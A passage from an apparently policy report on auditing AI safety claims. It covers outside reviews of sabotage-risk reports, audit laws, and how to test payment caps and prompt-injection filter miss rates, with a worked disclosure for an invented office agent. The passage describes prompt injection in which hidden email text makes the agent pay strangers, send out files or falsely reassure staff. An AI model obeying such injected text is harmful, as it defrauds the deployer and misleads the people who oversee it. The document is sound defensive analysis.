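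Other evaluators review the developer's evidence and arguments. METR, a non-profit research organisation, has done this for Anthropic's reports on the risk that a model might sabotage people's work. In the first such review, METR (2025) received an unredacted internal critique of the report and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend, but could not publish the answers.

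In 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a revised version. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix describing its review process and how the two reviews differed. Readers can therefore see how METR's opinion changed, but not everything it relied on.

Both arrangements leave the developer in control of much of what the reviewer sees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged a similar problem with the company's reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and he says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). An evaluator inside the company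 might notice a bad test result that the published report left out, but someone who works beside the staff every day may come to see the product as they do.

### Laws that require audits

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Illinois had gone further in July, when it became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The yearly audits start in January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

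Illinois requires a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer follows the rules and its own published framework. The audit doesn't test whether the framework's commitments are strong enough, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The companies' frameworks also contain little about how the companies would check themselves. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks a score of zero on internal audit.

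The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require yearly compliance audits of large developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their mitigations are adequate.

The evaluator would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The report would have to name any "material weakness", a term from financial auditing, and describe any limits on the evaluator's access.

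Evaluators would have a reason to report the weaknesses they find. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. But this rule might encourage evaluators to list every conceivable weakness, much as product liability encourages manufacturers to warn about everything. An evaluator could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

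The public might learn less than the regulator, because a developer could redact details from its published compliance audit to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The redacted details could include the fact that one of these mechanisms often fails. The developer would have to justify the redaction and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, although another clause of the July text mentions sending only the redacted report.

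OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The bill defines adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to measure either, so it is unclear how evaluators would decide what is adequate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized a separate OpenAI proposal for leaving measurement methods and the institutions that would apply them largely unspecified. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend.

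The bill covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The payment agent's customers would still have to ask for an audit in their contracts.

### Checking a limit

An auditor can check the payment cap without fooling the model, by using a short program in its place to send requests straight to the payment service. The auditor could request $501. On a day when the agent has already paid $1,500, the auditor could also request two $400 payments at the same moment. Either payment alone is within the limits, but together they would bring the day's total to $2,300, so the provider's claim is false if the service allows both.

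The rest of the work is mostly a review of the design and settings:

1. List every password, card number and permission the agent holds, and look for another way to move money, such as refunds.
2. Find out who can change the cap, and whether the agent can.
3. Read the record of past changes, as a SOC 2 auditor would, to see whether the cap was in force all year.
4. Visit a sample of customers to see whether they meet the conditions of use.

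The last step is easy to skip because the provider hires the auditor but doesn't control its customers' systems. If the auditor can't visit customers, the audit report should state that nobody has checked the conditions.

Even a validated limit can fail, as OpenAI's test environment did in July 2026. Auditors should therefore name the strongest attacker they considered when they reviewed a limit. The provider should repeat the audit when the limit's assumptions change, such as when it adds a tool or puts a more capable model behind the same limit.

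### Checking a rate

Checking a miss rate takes far more testing. Suppose the provider claims that its filter misses at most 1% of a certain kind of hostile email. An auditor who tries 300 different emails of that kind and finds no misses can accept the claim with 95% confidence. But a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the claimed maximum, would miss at least one of the 300 about 78% of the time and fail the audit.

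The auditor could instead use 3,000 emails and allow up to 20 misses. The better filter would then pass about 92% of the time, while a filter that missed 1% would pass less than 5% of the time. Preparing this many emails is a lot of work to check one number, especially since they have to differ from one another and some should come from people who have studied the filter.

The provider must not see the test emails before the audit, because it could train the filter to catch them. The auditor can't keep using the same set for long, since the provider learns something about it from each audit. Audited rates go out of date, so each should come with the version number, the test date and an expiry date.

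An auditor also has to look for tests that the provider left out. A provider could run five sets of attacks and publish only the best result, and an auditor who repeated that one test would confirm the result. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen. For miss rates, that means logging every test and writing down the pass mark before the test begins.

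### Auditors the provider chooses

Providers usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor may test only what the provider asks about. The 720-attempt test that Anthropic commissioned could reveal little about auto mode's own protection, even if the testers did everything correctly.

The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bar developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result. An auditor could still feel pressure to please the developer in order to be hired again the next year. Rice and Weber's finding about fees for other services suggests that such pressure matters even in a profession with strict independence rules.

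Anthropic (2026) calls looking for a lenient reviewer "evaluator shopping". It proposes that governments rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Companies could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on one customer. Evaluators would keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about the developer's behaviour during the review.

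Under medical-device law, a manufacturer can choose the notified body that assesses its device, but it can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal. An AI standard could similarly require providers to list every outside test they commissioned in the past year, including those they chose not to publish.

Independent auditors also need the skill to check what is disclosed. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is still inside the companies that build it. But outside evaluators are growing. One of them, METR, announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

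While skilled evaluators remain scarce, a standard could reserve them mainly for checking rates and harms that aren't limited by any boundary. Customers can test the payment cap themselves, so they could easily discover a careless or dishonest audit of it, but few can write 3,000 new attacks to check an audited miss rate.

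## A worked disclosure for one AI agent

Customers and auditors can check a protection only if the provider has written down what it should do and which danger it addresses. Large companies rarely do this. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Of the top 100 by market value, 71 reported some mitigation for AI risks, but companies rarely linked their mitigations to a specific risk.

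### Formats for reporting mitigations

A common format could start from a shared list of mitigations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks in four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) explains that many of these mitigations are described without specifying which risks they address. Only seven of the 13 frameworks explicitly matched mitigations to risks. The classification also does not evaluate how well the mitigations work, what they cost or how they interact.

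Companies can also report through the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary questionnaire. In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports, which reviewers found hard to compare. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, has more structured questions and covers agents explicitly. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can still complete the questionnaire without naming any risk it faces.

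ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, requires a list of every control with a reason for including or excluding it. A provider could justify including an email filter without mentioning how many attacks it misses. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for recording risks, the planned response to each and the person responsible, but the workbook is for an organisation's own use.

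*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. It covers what developers tested, how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. The same information would be useful in a disclosure about a filter. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a report card to make evaluation results understandable to people outside AI research, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps them. *LITMUS* (2026) also mentions AI Risk Profiles, a 2024 template for disclosing risks before deployment.

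A company buying an agent needs the risk, the control, the test result and the person responsible in one document. It also needs the conditions of use and a date after which it should stop relying on the figures.

### Three controls on an office agent

Suppose a provider sells an office agent that reads outside email, searches company files, and sends messages and payments. The agent, the companies and all their figures are invented, but the product is ordinary. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that many of the agent tools in use by early 2026 were designed to support finance and business operations.

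The provider hired outside testers in November 2026. They counted an attack as successful if the email got past the filter and the agent then tried to follow the email's instructions.

| | Injection filter | Payment limits in code | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hidden text in an email makes the agent pay a stranger or send out files. | A hijacked agent empties the bank account. | A large fraudulent payment goes out. |
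| Kind of control | Rate-reducing | Bounding | Rate-reducing |
| Measured rate or limit | One attempt each: 30 of 3,000 different attacks succeeded, or 1% (95% interval 0.7% to 1.4%). Up to 50 attempts each: 34 of 100 succeeded, or 34% (25% to 44%). | Without approval: $500 a payment and $2,000 a day. With approval: a further $10,000 a day. | Staff approved 30 of 120 planted fraudulent payments, or 25% (18% to 33%), at one attempt each. |
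| Assumptions | Attackers are no more skilled than the testers, who studied the filter for two weeks. | Every payment goes through the payment service. The agent cannot change the limits. | Reviewers are as careful as the 14 who took part in the test. |
| Known gaps | Text inside images, and languages other than English. | Leaked files and misleading messages. | The test did not include false reassurance from the agent. |
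| Conditions of use | Keep the filter on. Keep confidential folders out of the agent's reach. | Give the agent no other means of paying. Check the bank statement every Friday. | Compare bank details with the supplier record. Give each reviewer at most 20 requests a day. |
| Who accepted the residual risk | Provider's head of security, deployer's managing director | Deployer's finance director | Deployer's finance director |
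| When the statement lapses | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model or filter changes or a working attack becomes public | When anyone changes a limit or adds a tool | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the approval screen changes |

The testers also ran the 3,000 attacks with the filter off, and 540 succeeded. Without that comparison, a reader could not tell whether the filter or the model itself had stopped the 2,970 attacks that failed with the filter on. The interval for human approval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 120 decisions as independent although only 14 people made them.

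Naming the people who accepted the risk gives the deployer someone to question. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar rule for much larger risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the office agent's case, the finance director owns the risk of theft, so someone else should check the limits.

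### The disclosed exposure

Suppose a deployer receives 200 different hostile emails a year. If each independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Replacing 1% with the two ends of the 95% interval gives a range of 75% to 94%. The deployer should therefore expect an attack to succeed and consider how much damage it could do.

Payments go out only on weekdays, and the company checks its bank statement every Friday evening. If that check catches every theft, an attacker has at most five days:

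- without approval: 5 × $2,000 = $10,000
- with approval: 5 × $10,000 = $50,000
- both together: $60,000

Most of that $60,000 depends on staff approving fraudulent requests. If all 200 emails ask for a large payment and reviewers are as likely to approve a successful attacker's request as a planted one, each email has a 0.25% chance of getting the money (1% × 25%). The chance of at least one large theft over the year is about 39%. But an email that fools the agent may be unusually good at fooling people too, just as Anthropic's testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed. If reviewers approved every request from a successful attack, the chance would be the full 87%, so the provider should disclose a range of 39% to 87%.

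None of these limits protects the company's files. In the worst case, the company loses every file the agent can read, and the deployer can reduce that worst-case loss only by letting the agent read fewer files.

### What one new tool does to the figures

In March the deployer connects the agent to the company's card processor so that the agent can handle customer refunds. Refunds do not go through the payment service. The table compares this change with a simpler one, in which the finance director raises the daily limit on unapproved payments from $2,000 to $20,000.

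| Line in the disclosure | After raising the daily limit | After adding the refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of test attacks succeeded | Still applies | Lapses, because nobody tested attacks that ask for refunds |
| At most $500 a payment without approval | True | False if the money leaves as a refund |
| At most $2,000 a day without approval | False, now $20,000 | False, no known limit |
| At most $60,000 a week in total | False, now $150,000 | False, no known limit |
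| Staff approved 25% of planted frauds | Still applies | Still applies to payments, but refunds never reach a reviewer |

The finance director can calculate the effect of the higher limit. The refund tool is more dangerous because it leaves the company with no maximum, and whoever connected it may never have read the disclosure. The provider could make the agent's settings page calculate the weekly maximum from the current limits, and show "no known limit" instead when someone connects a tool that the provider has not reviewed.

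Software can't detect every reason for a statement to lapse. The filter's figures also expire when a working attack becomes public, but the provider may not hear about an attack that someone reported to another company. FLARE-AI, the tool for sending one flaw report to several companies, could help, but it delivered reports to only a few organisations when it launched in July 2026, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

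### One disclosure for three readers

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should decide what to publish by asking who will read it and what decisions it might inform. An accounts clerk decides whether to approve a payment, so the version for users can be very short:

> Hidden text in an email can make this agent ask for payments that nobody at your company wants. It can also make the agent tell you that a false invoice is genuine. Before you approve a payment, compare the bank details with the supplier record. If they differ, phone the supplier on the number you already have.

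The deployer has to decide what the agent may reach and how much it may spend. The full version for deployers consists of the table of controls, the calculations, and this summary at the top:

> If you receive 200 hostile emails a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one attack will succeed. An attacker could steal at most $10,000 in a week without your staff's approval, or $60,000 if your staff also approve fraudulent requests. These limits fail if the agent has any other way to pay. Nothing limits the loss of files that the agent can read.

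The restricted annex contains what an auditor needs to check those statements:

- the 30 emails that succeeded, including one that worked in 11 of 20 repeat runs
- the results of every test since January, including one that an earlier filter failed
- a log of 1,000 pairs of simultaneous payments, none of which exceeded a limit
- notes from visits to 12 customers, three of whom had saved a company card number where the agent could read it

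The provider should not leave the last item in the annex. The $10,000 limit was false for those three customers. A fraudster could use the information that some customers leave card numbers within reach, but a deployer who reads the item can delete them in a minute.

The version for users contains no secrets, so the provider can publish it. In their study of large companies, Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reports should supplement public ones, not replace them, because outsiders need a public record to compare companies and track changes over time.

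### Replacing a vague sentence

A provider's marketing department might prefer to reduce all of this to "Advanced protections reduce the risk of fraud." A buyer could not use that sentence to choose a spending limit. A better sentence of about the same kind would be:

> Hidden text in an email can make the agent attempt a payment, so the payment service sends no more than $2,000 a day without a person's approval.

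*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of statements about AI in companies' annual reports, uses a test that separates the two sentences. To count as substantive, a passage must name both a specific way harm could happen and a concrete response. Phrases such as "we monitor" do not count as mitigations. The first sentence has neither element, and the second has both. But the test measures only how specific a statement is, so the second sentence would pass even if the limit did not work. That sentence still needs its condition about other means of paying.

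### Small providers and copied forms

The filter's entry takes by far the most work. If a tester needs five minutes to write each attack, 3,000 attacks take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. A large company could easily spare the time, but a firm with four employees might decide not to test at all. Writing 300 attacks would take only 25 hours. Three successes would again give a rate of 1%, but the interval would widen to between 0.3% and 2.9%.

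A standard could also let a small provider write "not measured; assume every attack succeeds", much as medical-device makers may assume the worst when they cannot estimate a probability. The provider would then have to rely on its payment limits, which one person can test in an afternoon. This would be reasonable for a product that handles only small payments, but a poor choice for an agent with access to confidential files, because no limit would make up for the missing test.

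Providers of any size may be tempted to copy someone else's answers. *RiskRAG* (Rao and Bogucka, 2025) reports that only 14% of the model cards in its sample mentioned risks, and that 96% of those copied text from a small set of cards. The paper's tool drafts a risk report from 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents. In a study with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, it led people to choose models more carefully. A tool like this could save a small provider time describing hazards and known gaps, which similar products often share.

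Text copied from another provider's disclosure could not supply a provider's own test results, its limits or the names of the people who accepted the risk. A standard can make copying easier to spot by requiring the version number, test date and raw counts with every percentage. Two honest providers might well describe the same hazard in the same words, but if both report 30 successes in 3,000 attacks, an auditor should ask to see the test logs.
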